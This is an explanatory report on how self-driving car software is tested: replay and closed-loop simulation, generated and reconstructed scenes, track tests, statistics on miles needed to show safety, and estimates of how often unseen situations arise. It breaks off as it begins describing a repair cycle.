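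A larger dataset, WOD-E2E, adds unusual situations to Waymo's public recordings. According to Guan and colleagues, it scores plans by how well they agree with paths that human raters preferred, so a plan can score well without copying the driver. The score therefore depends on the raters and their instructions. Löwens and colleagues could not repeat their memory experiment on WOD-E2E because it doesn't include the car's position, so it remains unclear how well a planner could score without seeing the traffic.

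The similarly named NavSafe-∞ turns 280 safety-relevant events from real drives, in 28 categories, into closed-loop tests. Gao and colleagues report that the best of 20 learned planners succeeded in 62% of cases, while a planner that follows hand-written rules succeeded in 81%. They also report that planners that scored better on recordings did not reliably do better in these tests. Small improvements are also hard to judge on so few events. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) reports that a new way of selecting plans raised one planner's success rate on these events from 29.4% to 31.1%, a difference of about five events.

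Testers should start the replay of a rare event at the first image in which the hazard is visible, then measure how long the software takes to report it and to plan a response. A search for hard braking finds moments when the driver was already reacting, and if the replay starts there, the car's motion hints at the hazard. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react at 15 m/s travels 22.5 metres before the motion contains any such hint. Inserting a hazard that was never there, as Theodoridis and colleagues did, removes the hint entirely, because the human driver didn't react to it.

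## Testing in a world that reacts to the car

Testers need a closed loop, with either a simulated car or a real one on a closed track, to find out how a drive continues once the software makes a different choice from the human driver.

### One step of the loop

A simulated drive repeats the same steps, typically ten or more times per second:

1. The simulator produces the images that the car's cameras would record from its present position.
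2. The driving software processes them and requests some amount of steering and braking.
3. A model of the vehicle calculates where the car will be a tenth of a second later. Real brakes take time to build up pressure, so a good model delays the response.
4. The simulator moves the other road users, either along fixed paths or in response to the car.
5. The simulator produces new images from the new positions, and the loop starts again.

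Unlike in a replay, a small heading error therefore carries over to the next step unless the software corrects it.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) uses the term *reality gap* for differences between simulation and reality in the images, the behaviour of road users, and the car's dynamics and timing. A simulator can wait while the software processes an image, which leaves out the processing delay, so testers should add the delay they measured on the car's own computer.

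*In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reports what practitioners at several companies said about their testing. They judged a simulator by what it would be used to test, since one that is good enough for a planner may not be good enough for perception. They considered perception especially difficult to test in simulation because lighting, shadows and sensor effects are expensive to reproduce.

### Streets built by hand

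In CARLA, the simulator that Bench2Drive uses, people build streets, cars and pedestrians as three-dimensional models, and a graphics engine draws them, as in a computer game. The tester knows the exact position of every object, can repeat a scene with a single change, and can place the camera anywhere without degrading the image.

The drawback is that simulated worlds take a lot of work to build. *Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) notes that the simulator CARLA originally had two towns with 4.3 kilometres of road. Someone also has to invent the traffic, which may not resemble real traffic.

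For *DriveE2E*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recorded traffic at 15 junctions in Beijing for 100 hours with cameras mounted high above the road. They selected 800 scenes and rebuilt the junctions in the CARLA simulator. In each scene, the software under test replaces one of the recorded vehicles.

The high cameras also recorded road users that were hidden from that vehicle. When the researchers removed them, three of the four planners scored slightly higher, by at most 3.6 points out of 100, and the fourth scored 1.8 points lower. A scene built from a single car's recording may therefore be a little too easy, because it leaves out road users who were hidden from the car.

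### Rebuilding a recorded street

Other simulators build the street itself from a recorded drive. An early example is UniSim, developed by Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) at Waabi, a self-driving company. It uses the camera and lidar data from one drive to learn the shape and appearance of the background and of each moving object separately, until it can reproduce the recorded images.

The tester can then remove a car, change its path or insert one from another recording, and UniSim draws the scene from wherever the self-driving car goes. In one demonstration, an added vehicle drives head-on into the self-driving car's lane, and the software changes lanes to avoid it.

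The images keep the real street's textures, dirt and light, but they get worse as the car moves away from the recorded path. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, moving the camera 1 metre sideways shifts a van 10 metres ahead by 200 pixels in the image. If the simulator has placed the van's surface at 10.5 metres, it shifts the van by 190 pixels, an error of 10 pixels. If the camera moves 3 metres, the error is 29 pixels. The same mistake is invisible from the recorded position, because the surface lies on the same line of sight at either distance. A nearly perfect image on the recorded path is therefore weak evidence that the views beside it are accurate.

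Yang and colleagues show results for a path 2 metres to the left of the recorded one and describe this as the harder case. They use a second network to fill in regions missing from the recording.

### Adding a child beside a parked van

Suppose a car recorded a drive past a parked van at 8 m/s (29 km/h), leaving a gap of 2 metres. The software under test would pass 1 metre closer to the van. The tester moves the car accordingly and adds a child who steps out in front of the van, timed to reach the car's path just as the car arrives. The van hides her until she comes out past its side, so the cameras have her in view only while she crosses the gap:

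| Gap between car and van | Child's speed | Time in view | Distance the car covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m (as recorded) | 1.5 m/s | 1.33 s | 10.7 m |
| 2 m (as recorded) | 3 m/s | 0.67 s | 5.3 m |
| 1 m (moved) | 1.5 m/s | 0.67 s | 5.3 m |
| 1 m (moved) | 3 m/s | 0.33 s | 2.7 m |

With a delay of 0.5 seconds and hard braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 8 metres to stop, so it can stop in time only in the first case. In the other three, even detecting the child in the first possible image would not prevent the collision. The planner has to slow the car before it reaches the van or keep it further away from the van, so these failures are planning errors.

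Suppose a tester changes a child's coat from yellow to grey, and the detector takes 0.4 seconds longer to detect her. The car travels another 3.2 metres before it starts braking, and it hits her at about 3 m/s.

How far to trust each result depends on which parts of the images it relies on:

| Part of the image | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Road, houses and side of the van | Measured, then redrawn from 1 metre away |
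| Surfaces that no recorded image shows | Invented by the simulator |
| Reflections in the van's windows | Measured from the old position, so wrong from the new one unless the simulator recalculates them |
| Child's size, path and speed | Chosen by the tester |
| Child's coat and way of walking | Copied from another recording or invented |
| Child's shadow and the light on her coat | Calculated or invented |

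The first result depends only on distances and speeds, so it holds even if the images are crude. The 0.4 seconds depends on how the simulator draws a coat that no camera recorded on that street. Before acting on that figure, the tester should repeat the test with a physical dummy in both coats.

### Generating the images

A *generative world model* is a neural network trained on a large collection of videos to produce the next images of a scene from the previous images and the car's movements. It can therefore produce views far from any recorded path and objects that were never in the recorded scene.

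Waymo (2026) described its own world model in February. It builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind, and produces camera images and lidar data. Engineers can control the car's path and the layout of the road and its users, or set the weather and time of day with a written description. The examples include a tornado, a flooded street and an elephant. Waymo claims that the images stay realistic on routes where reconstructions fail because the recording lacks the necessary views.

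The announcement supports this with videos but no measurements. It doesn't report, for instance, how often Waymo's detector makes the same errors on generated and real images. Waymo acknowledges that quality is harder to keep stable in longer simulations, and says a more efficient version of the model can handle longer scenes.

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), a technical report from June, explains in more detail how such a model fits into the loop. A separate program, AlpaSim, moves the car and sends OmniDreams a bare diagram of the scene, with lines for lanes and boxes for road users. OmniDreams turns the diagram into camera images, using a written description of the surroundings and its own previous images. Nvidia trained it on about 21,000 hours of driving from 15 countries.

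In Nvidia's measurements, the single-camera version of OmniDreams produced 68 images per second on one graphics processor, fast enough for real-time testing. Nvidia also turned OmniDreams into a driving model, which had a collision rate of 4.2%, compared with 6.9% for Alpamayo 1.5. Neither result shows that a detector reacts to the generated images as it would to real ones.

The design also limits how much the world reacts to the car. Other road users follow paths taken from a recording or otherwise prepared in advance. The view changes when the car brakes, but a pedestrian's box continues along its path unless another program moves it. The four-camera version produces 16 images per camera at a time, which cover about half a second at 30 images per second. A car at 15 m/s therefore travels 8 metres before a new decision can affect what its cameras show.

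Tesla has a similar tool, but the available evidence is weaker. According to Teslamagz, a website about the company, engineers can use it to add fog or a running pedestrian and to repeat situations in which FSD made an error. The article gives no measurements.

Rare objects are the main reason to use generated scenes, but they are also the hardest to verify. The generator's training videos contain few elephants on roads, so it may get an elephant's size, gait or lidar reflections wrong. If the detector misses a generated elephant, the fault could lie in either the detector or the generator. If the detector finds it, it might still miss a real elephant at dusk, because the generated one may look cleaner and more typical than what a real camera would record. Generated scenes are therefore better for finding possible failures than for showing that the car is safe.

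### Simulating perception errors without images

Testers can avoid these problems by leaving out the images and giving the planner a list of objects instead. In an early essay, *Robotic Driving Simulator*, Templeton proposed starting with a perfect list until the car makes no mistakes, then adding errors until it drives unsafely. Piazzoni and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they deleted vehicles from the list.

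The errors have to resemble real ones, though. Wong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Uber, trained a network on paired lists of the objects actually present in a scene and the objects a real lidar-based system reported. Given a new scene, the network produces a list with similar misses, false alarms and position errors. A tester can create a scene in minutes just by sketching boxes and paths on a map.

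They then compared the planner's behaviour with real and simulated lists. For every 100 scenes in which the real list led to a planned collision, their figures imply these results for one of the two planners:

| Simulated list | Collisions reproduced | Extra collisions |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 58 | 10 |
| Simple random errors | 93 | about 170 |
| Errors learned from the scene | 74 | 14 |

Testing with a perfect list missed 42 of the 100 collisions. Adding random errors reproduced nearly all of them, but only because it made the planner collide in far too many scenes. The learned errors were more realistic because the network takes into account that, for instance, a partly hidden pedestrian is easier to miss.

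This method can test a planner with little computation, but it can't reveal a new weakness in perception. The child beside the van is only a box on the map, so a grey coat and a yellow one produce the same list. A new version of the perception software makes different errors, so the developers have to retrain the error network.

### Dummies on a closed track

On a closed track, the camera, the light and the brakes are real. A moving platform can pull a child dummy out from behind a van at a set speed, and nobody gets hurt if the car hits it.

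Time limits how many situations testers can try on a track. Three gaps, three speeds, four coats and three kinds of light make 108 combinations, or 540 runs if each is repeated five times. At ten minutes per run, this takes 90 hours, not counting the wait for rain or dusk. In Yu and colleagues' simulator, the planner UniAD took 103 seconds per scene, so one computer could finish 540 runs in about 15 hours. It makes sense to run all the combinations in simulation, then repeat on the track those where the car nearly failed and some that it passed easily.

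A dummy on a test track also only imitates a pedestrian on a street. Its legs may move stiffly, and a wide, empty track lacks a street's background. Testers can compare the detector's responses to the dummy and a real person by filming both in the same place with the car parked.

Testers can also combine a real car with virtual objects, which a computer inserts into the sensor data while the car drives. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares this *mixed reality* with full simulation. Fully simulated camera images matched the real ones poorly, while mixed reality was closer on every measure. In full simulation, the lidar's distances to obstacles were off by 11 centimetres on average and by more than a metre at worst.

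Mixed reality also has weaknesses, as the inserted objects lined up less well near the edge of the image. The normal working range was only 40 to 120 centimetres, which suggests a small model vehicle, so the figures don't apply directly to full-size cars. But mixed reality's advantage is plausible at any scale, since only the inserted object is artificial.

### How large the gap is

Yu and colleagues rated the likeness of their rebuilt junctions at 91% for lanes and 89% for the size and appearance of pedestrians. These ratings don't show whether a detector would respond to simulated and real images in the same way. A detector they trained on the simulated images had an average precision for vehicles of 0.632 in simulation but only 0.129 on real recordings from nuScenes. The same kind of detector trained on nuScenes scored 0.591 on the real recordings.

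The drop is only partly due to simulation. The nuScenes recordings also come from different cities and cameras, and Yu and colleagues attribute most of the loss to differences in the sensor data, such as resolution and compression. They point out that detectors also lose accuracy when they move from one real dataset to another.

Xie, Rößle and colleagues (2026), in *WorkIng*, provide figures that help to separate these causes. They recorded 32 kilometres of driving through a construction site on a German motorway, by day and by night. They also built motorway work zones in CARLA and gave the simulated car the same arrangement of sensors. They then trained three detectors on different data and tested them all on the real construction site. The mAP by day was:

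| Training data | Camera | Lidar | Camera and lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same construction site | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Other real roads | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| CARLA only | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

The camera detector trained only in CARLA was almost useless on the real site. But training on other real roads with similar sensors also lowered the score, from 0.37 to 0.11, so much of the loss comes from the unfamiliar place and its objects. The results in the top row are also inflated, because the training and test recordings come from the same site.

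Simulated images helped when Xie and colleagues added them to real ones. The camera detector scored 0.41 by day and 0.44 at night, up from 0.37 and 0.40 when trained on both sets of real recordings. Templeton had warned that a system trained on simulated data would just learn the simulation's artefacts. That warning fits the bottom row of the table, but not the results with mixed data.

The simulator was also an easier test. Detectors trained and tested in CARLA scored 0.56 with a camera and 0.97 with lidar, while those trained and tested on the construction site scored 0.37 and 0.76. Developers shouldn't expect simulator scores to hold on the road.

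Both studies trained detectors in simulation and tested them on real images. Testers usually do the reverse. They take software trained on real images and run it in a simulator, and these figures don't measure the gap in that direction.

### Checking the simulator

Testers can measure that gap by running the same detector on real and simulated versions of one scene. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) takes this approach, pairing images from KITTI, a dataset of real drives, with images from Virtual KITTI 2, which copies the camera's path frame by frame. Three networks, for steering, drivable road and lane lines, process both versions without retraining, so any difference in their outputs must come from the images.

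Testers should compare the individual errors as well as the totals. Suppose a detector misses 100 of 1,000 pedestrians in the real images and 100 in the simulated ones. The miss rates are equal, but if only 50 of the missed pedestrians are the same, a developer who relies on the simulator will work on 50 misses that don't occur in the real images and overlook 50 that do. Testers can then check whether the disagreements occur mostly at night, at long range or with certain kinds of clothing.

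Testers should check a reconstructed street from positions off the recorded path. They can drive the street twice, the second time 1 metre to the side of the first path, then reconstruct it from the first drive and compare simulated views along the second path with the images recorded there. Parked cars should be in the same places and the light should be similar on both drives, or the comparison will mix reconstruction errors with real changes in the scene.

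Replaying the human's drive in a simulator is a simple way to check the simulator's map and rules. In the turning tests by Gao and colleagues, one simulator counted 11% of the human drivers' recorded turns as leaving the road. Some drivers may have clipped a kerb, but errors in the map or in the car's position could also produce this result, and those errors would affect the software's score too.

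The most convincing check of a simulator is whether it reproduces real failures. Suppose the testers rebuild 40 such cases, run the version of the software that failed, and get the same failure in 30. The simulator then misses about a quarter of known failures, though with only 40 cases the true share could plausibly be from 13% to 41%. The testers also need to rebuild similar cases in which the software didn't fail, because otherwise a simulator that made it fail everywhere would appear perfect, like the random errors in Wong and colleagues' test.

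The same applies when a developer simulates a past crash to test a repair, as Uber did after the crash in Tempe. The old software should first crash in the simulation. If it doesn't, the simulator may have removed whatever made the situation difficult, and avoiding the crash with the new version wouldn't show that the repair works. Because results vary from run to run, the testers should run each version several times.

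### Simulated road users follow rules

Other road users can behave unrealistically even when the images are good. In DriveE2E, they repeat their recorded movements whatever the test car does. In one failure that Yu and colleagues illustrate, the test car accelerates too slowly and the vehicle behind runs into it. The researchers chose recorded movements because existing models of reacting drivers can behave erratically at busy junctions and nobody has established how to judge their realism.

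When simulated road users do react to the test car, their behaviour depends on the numbers in their rules. Suppose the test car brakes at 3 m/s² from 15 m/s, and another car is following 15 metres behind at the same speed. If the simulated driver behind reacts after 0.8 seconds and brakes equally hard, the following car stops 3 metres behind the test car. If the driver reacts after 1.2 seconds, it hits the test car. The test car's software behaves identically in both runs, so whether the cars collide depends on the reaction time the tester chose.

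The rules that control simulated pedestrians can hide more serious faults. If every simulated pedestrian stops when a car approaches, software that never brakes for people will pass. Testers should include pedestrians who hesitate, turn back or don't notice the car, and report the results for each kind of behaviour. They can also compare how often simulated and recorded pedestrians stop for cars at the same distances and speeds.

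Very aggressive road users distort the results in the other direction. Gao and colleagues report that HUGSIM, one of the simulators in their study, adds vehicles to 81% of its scenarios and, in a quarter of all scenarios, steers one into the test car. The recorded human drive, which can't react to the added vehicles, scores 0.88 without them and 0.15 with them. Such scenarios are useful for testing emergency manoeuvres, but their collision rate can't be used to estimate the rate in ordinary traffic.

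### Software tuned to the simulator

Software can also adapt to the faults of a particular simulator. Gao and colleagues tested seven driving models on AlpaSim. The three whose developers had trained them or reported results on it passed 54 to 76% of turns, while the other four passed at most 19%. One of those four, WA-JEPA, passed 9% on AlpaSim but 68% on HUGSIM, where its developers had reported results.

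This can happen without anyone cheating. If developers try 20 versions and keep the one that does best in their simulator, they will tend to select a version that suits the simulator's images and its model of the car. A network trained on simulated images may also rely on details that real images lack, such as unusually sharp outlines around pedestrians.

Developers can detect such tuning by reserving a second simulator for final checks. Suppose a new version raises the pass rate from 70% to 80% in the developers' usual simulator, but both versions pass 55% of scenes in the second one. The improvement probably comes from tuning, and the developers should repeat some of the newly passed scenes on a track before relying on the improvement.

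## Estimating which situations the recordings missed

Even with better images, somebody has to think of a situation before testing it in a simulator or on a test track. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, makes this point about both in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018). Ed Olson, who runs the self-driving company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew (2026) the example of a person carrying a disco ball down the street. Few testers would have listed that. Testers can't name the situations missing from their recordings, but they can estimate how often a car will encounter one.

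### Why testers can't list everything

If testers describe each situation by ten factors, such as the weather, the light, the shape of the road and a pedestrian's clothing, and allow five values for each, there are 5^10, or 9,765,625, combinations. At 103 seconds per scene, the time UniAD took in Yu and colleagues' simulator, one computer would need 32 years to run them all. A thousand computers would need 12 days, but five more factors would multiply the number of combinations by 3,125, and the same computers would then need a century.

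Ten factors is also a short list. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) sorts conditions that can trigger failures into five groups: weather and light, the road and the objects around it, interference such as communication problems, other road users, and the car's own behaviour. These conditions depend on each other, so multiplying their separate frequencies can give a wrong estimate of how often they occur together. For example, if it rains 10% of the time and 5% of all pedestrians carry an open umbrella, multiplying gives 0.5% for pedestrians with open umbrellas in the rain. The actual figure is nearly ten times as high, because people open umbrellas when it rains.

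*Pairwise testing* is a common way to shorten the list. Testers choose a small set of cases in which every value of each factor occurs at least once with every value of every other factor. Snow, for example, occurs with each kind of light and each road shape. Two factors with five values each form 25 pairs, and a case can contain only one of them, so the set needs at least 25 cases.

Twenty-five cases are slightly too few for ten factors. In a set that small, each pair of values can occur only once. The first case shares its weather with four others, its light with four others, and so on for each factor. These must all be different cases, because a case that shared two values with the first would repeat a pair. Ten factors would therefore require 40 other cases, but there are only 24. Twenty-five cases can cover at most six factors, and covering ten takes a few dozen.

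The few dozen cases, out of nearly ten million, include every failure that two values are enough to cause. They leave out most failures that need three values, because any three factors have 125 combinations and 40 cases can contain at most 40 of them.

Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives an example of such a combination, in which a person has a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". People, poles and stop signs are all common in training data, but the right response depends on how they are combined. Pairwise testing also leaves out any factor that nobody listed, and it doesn't show how often each case occurs on the road.

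### Known and unknown situations in ISO 21448

The car industry has a standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise although nothing in the car is broken. Its subject is the *safety of the intended functionality*, or SOTIF. A camera system that works as designed but can't recognise a trailer against a bright sky falls under this standard, while a failed computer chip falls under an older one, ISO 26262. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) explains that ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether they are safe and whether developers know about them in advance. For a camera-based car, the four groups might contain:

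| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | A stopped car in daylight, tested many times | A person with a disco ball, whom the system would detect although nobody has tested it |
| Unsafe | A white trailer against a bright sky | A failure that nobody has yet imagined or observed |

Developers can make a known unsafe situation safe by improving the software, or exclude it from the operating domain, but they first have to find the unknown ones. According to *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), they repeatedly look for events that trigger failures, correct the cause and add the situation to a catalogue. In principle, this process reduces the need for billions of test miles. But if there are very many rare triggers, finding enough of them may cost more than a developer can afford.

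The catalogue's length doesn't show how much is still missing, either. A developer who has corrected 5,000 situations may have found nearly all the dangerous ones or hardly any, so they also need to measure the failure rate. The white paper describes how developers of automatic emergency braking can set the target. They take the probability of a rear-end collision without the system from field data, then calculate how many kilometres they must record to show that dangerous events are rarer than that.

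### How many miles without a death are enough

The calculation is simplest when testers have observed no events. If an event has a probability *p* in each trial, the chance of *n* trials without it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* × *p* is about 3. Testers who observe no event in *n* trials can therefore put a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on its rate, a result known as the *rule of three*. If the true rate were higher than this bound, *n* trials would pass without an event less than one time in 20.

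When the failure being counted is a death, each mile driven is a trial. The United States had 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2023, so a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 238 million miles without a death to show that its rate is lower. According to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), the rate fell to 1.10 in 2025, which raises the distance to 273 million miles. Potter reports a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026 in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*. That rate would require 294 million miles, but the rate is usually lower in the first half of a year than in the second.

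Kalra and Paddock made this calculation in *Driving to Safety*, published in 2016 by the research organisation RAND. They used the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and arrived at 275 million miles, which 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would cover in 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than only showing that it is below a limit, requires (1.96 / 0.2)², or 96, deaths. At the human rate, the 100 cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many, which would take about 400 years. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is below the human rate.

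Fleets have grown since then. Waymo adds about 50 million miles a quarter. At that rate, it would cover 275 million miles in less than a year and a half, but 8.8 billion would take 44 years.

Even a good fleet can easily fail such a test. A fleet as safe as human drivers has only a 5% chance of completing the distance without a death. A fleet twice as safe has a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance. A single death raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so at the 2025 rate the fleet would then need about 430 million miles to pass.

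Kalra and Paddock treat the human death rate as exactly known and assume that every mile carries the same, independent risk. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Thomas, 2016) adds the condition that the cars must drive in the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers. This matters because human death rates vary widely by place. In 2025 the rate was 0.57 deaths per 100 million miles in Massachusetts and 1.52 in Mississippi, so showing that the cars are safer than local drivers would take about 526 million miles in Massachusetts and 197 million in Mississippi.

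Cars that run the same software don't fail independently, as Koopman points out in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* If a power cut turns off all the traffic lights, then even if 98% of 1,000 robotaxis cope, the other 20 get into trouble at the same time. Statistically, one power cut with 1,000 cars on the road is closer to one trial than to 1,000.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post by a researcher who reworked the problem with colleagues, raises a different objection. Kalra and Paddock consider only the miles a car has driven, but nobody would put a car on the road without earlier evidence that it is safe. It is more useful to ask how much the driving adds to that evidence.

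Suppose earlier tests leave a developer 90% sure that the car has a tenth of the human death rate, with a 10% chance that it has ten times the human rate. After 27 million miles without a death, that 10% chance falls to 0.6%. But if the worse possibility is a car with only twice the human rate, the same miles reduce its chance only to 6%. The researcher accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the result depends heavily on the developer's initial confidence.

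### Estimating how often something new appears

Testers can learn sooner what their recordings lack by counting kinds of situation instead of deaths. Suppose they cut the recordings into a million ten-second segments, about 2,800 hours in all, and assign each segment to a kind, such as "cyclist beside a parked van at dusk". Some kinds appear thousands of times, and 300 appear exactly once. The *Good-Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, gives the chance that the next segment is of a new kind:

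kinds seen once / number of segments = 300 / 1,000,000 = 0.03%

This is one segment in 3,333, so a new kind appears about every nine hours of driving.

This works because, if the segments are in random order, the next one has almost the same chance of being a new kind as the last one had. Exactly 300 of the million segments are of a kind that occurs nowhere else in the recordings, so the last one had a chance of 300 in a million of being a new kind when the car recorded it.

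Real segments are not in random order. A street parade that holds up the car for two minutes fills 12 segments in a row, so parades don't count as a kind seen once, even though the car encountered only one. This makes the estimate too low. Testers can avoid this by counting each encounter once, however long it lasts.

The system may still handle a new kind correctly. If it does so for 99% of new kinds, it fails on one about every 900 hours. The testers can estimate that percentage by holding some rare kinds out of training, as in the tests with unfamiliar objects.

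The system may also do badly on kinds of situation it has encountered only a few times. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) therefore extends the idea to the share of use that falls in kinds with fewer than a chosen number of examples, such as five. It splits overall accuracy into accuracy on well-covered kinds and accuracy on the rest. Suppose 5% of driving falls in poorly covered kinds, where the system makes an error in 10% of segments, compared with 0.1% elsewhere. Its overall accuracy is then 99.4%, but 84% of its errors occur in the poorly covered kinds.

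### The answer depends on what counts as a kind

Here are three invented ways to sort the same million segments:

| What defines a kind | Kinds seen once | A new kind appears |
|---|---|---|
| Type of road user | 3 | every 926 hours |
| Also light and position | 300 | every 9 hours |
| Also weather, clothing and what hides the road user | 60,000 | every 3 minutes |

The road is equally unusual in all three rows. If testers describe segments in so much detail that no two are alike, the estimate rises to 100%.

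Pal and colleagues found the same effect in recordings from motion sensors worn on the body. Sorting the data by activity gave 14 kinds. Adding the sensor's tilt raised the number to 44, and adding how vigorously the person moved raised it to 78. The share of data in poorly covered kinds rose each time. With a still finer division, about 95% of the data belonged to kinds with fewer than five examples. They got about the same figure for hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis and conclude that the method works across unrelated fields. But a high share is unsurprising with only 275 admissions and many possible diagnoses. They also calculated these shares from the recorded cases alone, so the shares don't account for kinds that never appeared.

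A good definition puts two situations in the same kind if the system handles them about equally well. If the system misses 1% of pedestrians in dark coats and 1% in yellow ones, the definition doesn't need to include colour. Colour did matter for an early perception system that Koopman's team found had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data contained neither rain nor construction zones. Testers should choose the definition before they count, because a developer can make the estimate look better just by merging kinds.

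### Koopman's long-tail argument

Developers usually improve a system by driving, noting each failure and fixing its cause. Koopman argues in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that this may never make a car safe enough if surprises come from a very large number of rare kinds. His slides compare two imaginary cars that each encounter an unsafe surprise once per million miles. Both drive a billion test miles, and the developers fix every kind of surprise they observe:

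| | Short tail | Long tail |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during the test | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Kinds observed | almost certainly all 100 | about 1,000 |
| Distance between surprises after the fixes | practically unlimited | 1.01 million miles |

In the long-tail case, the developers have done all the work that could reasonably be expected of them, but the car is only 1% safer. A fleet of these cars driving 200 million miles a year, as Waymo's fleet now does, would still have about 200 unsafe surprises a year.

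A mixture of the two is more likely in practice. Suppose half of the surprises come from 50 common kinds and the other half from 50,000 rare ones. A billion miles of testing and fixing then roughly doubles the distance between surprises, to 2.02 million miles, but the next billion raises it only to 2.04 million. Early progress is therefore a poor guide to how far the same method will go.

Koopman chose his numbers to illustrate the argument, and the slide about the real world has a question mark after "heavy tail distribution". Developers can use the Good-Turing estimate to check which case they are in. With the short tail, each kind of surprise occurs about ten times during the test and almost none occur only once, so the next surprise will almost certainly be of a kind already seen. With the long tail, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are the only ones of their kind, so there is a 99% chance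 that the next one will be new.

### Can one rare case teach the system about others?

The table assumes that each fix repairs only one kind of surprise. Supporters of learned systems can reply that a network trained on a sofa in the road may also avoid a mattress. If each fix in the long-tail case repaired 50 kinds of surprise, without overlap, the developers would remove about half of all surprises and double the distance between them. To make surprises ten times rarer, each fix would have to repair about 90 kinds.

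Some evidence supports this reply. Training ReCogDrive on inserted hazards also improved its response to animals, though it had probably already learned about animals, and the right response was always to brake. In Koopman's stop sign example, the right response depends on a detail, so learning to wait for the construction worker could make the car wait at ordinary stop signs too.

Koopman also warns that retraining can fail to fix even the case it was meant for, and cites Waymo's trouble with school buses. He speculates that end-to-end training makes bad behaviour harder to correct.

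Developers can measure how far a fix carries over to related situations. For example, they can collect 30 such situations, train the system on ten, and test it on the other 20, along with some ordinary scenes that the fix might have made worse. If the failure rate on the 20 falls from 60% to 20%, the fix carries over well within that group. They would need to repeat the test with other groups to find out whether that result is typical.

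Koopman proposes making the car recognise when it is in a strange situation and reduce the risk, as people do when something feels wrong. If a car recognised 90% of surprises in time and slowed down safely, dangerous surprises would come 10 million miles apart instead of 1 million, and nobody would have to predict the kinds of surprise in advance. Present methods are far from this. The unfamiliarity scores that Montoya and colleagues tested missed most unfamiliar objects, and Koopman notes that machine learning tends to be overconfident in such cases.

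### Moving to a new city or season

All these estimates assume that the next mile resembles the recorded ones. A new city can break this assumption even if the recordings include every kind of object in it. Suppose the car fails once every 10,000 miles in rain at night and once every million miles otherwise. It then fails about once every 500,000 miles in a city where 1% of its miles are in rain at night, but about once every 92,000 miles, with the same software, in a city where 10% are.

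Testers can correct for such a change if they know the failure rate in each condition and how common the condition is in the new place. They can't correct for conditions the car has never driven in, since no amount of driving in Phoenix puts an upper limit on the failure rate in snow. Koopman also mentions common objects that recordings miss because of the season, such as heavy parkas in summer, and local habits, such as placing chairs in the street to reserve a parking space.

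A short trial in the new city shows how much of the old evidence applies. At the old rate of one new kind of situation per 3,333 segments, the testers would expect about three in the first 10,000 segments, or 28 hours of driving. If they find 40, the car is meeting a new kind every 42 minutes instead of every nine hours, and the old recordings are a poor guide to the new city. If they find three or four, the mix of familiar kinds may still have changed, so they should also compare that mix with the one in the old recordings.

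They can then decide separately for each type of evidence:

| Evidence from earlier tests | New city | New season | New software version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance on a dry road | Still valid | Check cold tyres | Valid if the braking control is unchanged |
| Detection range in clear daylight | Check a sample | Repeat for low sun and snow | Measure again, partly by replay |
| How often new kinds appear | Estimate again | Estimate again | Still valid on the same routes |
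| Miles without a death | Count in part | Count in part | Count in part |

Testers can count each old mile as a fraction of a mile. If each of 200 million old miles counts as half a mile, the total is 100 million, and the upper bound on the death rate doubles from 1.5 to 3 per 100 million miles. Testers choose the fraction by judgement, so they should show how the result changes with other values.

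### Moving to a new software version

The old version of the software drove the recorded miles, although the new version will drive on the same roads. The new version's failure rate is at most the old rate plus the rate of new failures, which are those the old version would have avoided. To show that an update adds at most 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles, developers would have to compare the two versions over 3 billion miles without finding a new fatal failure, according to the rule of three. They can get some of those miles by replaying recordings, but each replay is useful only until the two versions choose different actions.

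An update needs less evidence if it affects only some situations. Suppose it changes only how the car responds to traffic lights, which matter on 5% of its miles. The developers need 150 million miles with traffic lights instead of 3 billion of all kinds, provided they can show that the car behaves the same everywhere else. They can often show this when they change a hand-written rule, but rarely when they retrain an end-to-end network, because retraining can slightly change the network's response to every image.

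## Monitoring cars in service and checking that repairs work

Some failures appear only after a new software version is on public roads, however carefully the developers have tested it. Developers therefore keep collecting data from cars in service to find and repair failures. Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026 show how hard this is, because some failures returned after the company released a repair.

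### The repair cycle

Suppose a robotaxi stops for a school bus, then drives on while the bus's stop arm is still out. A repair takes eight steps:

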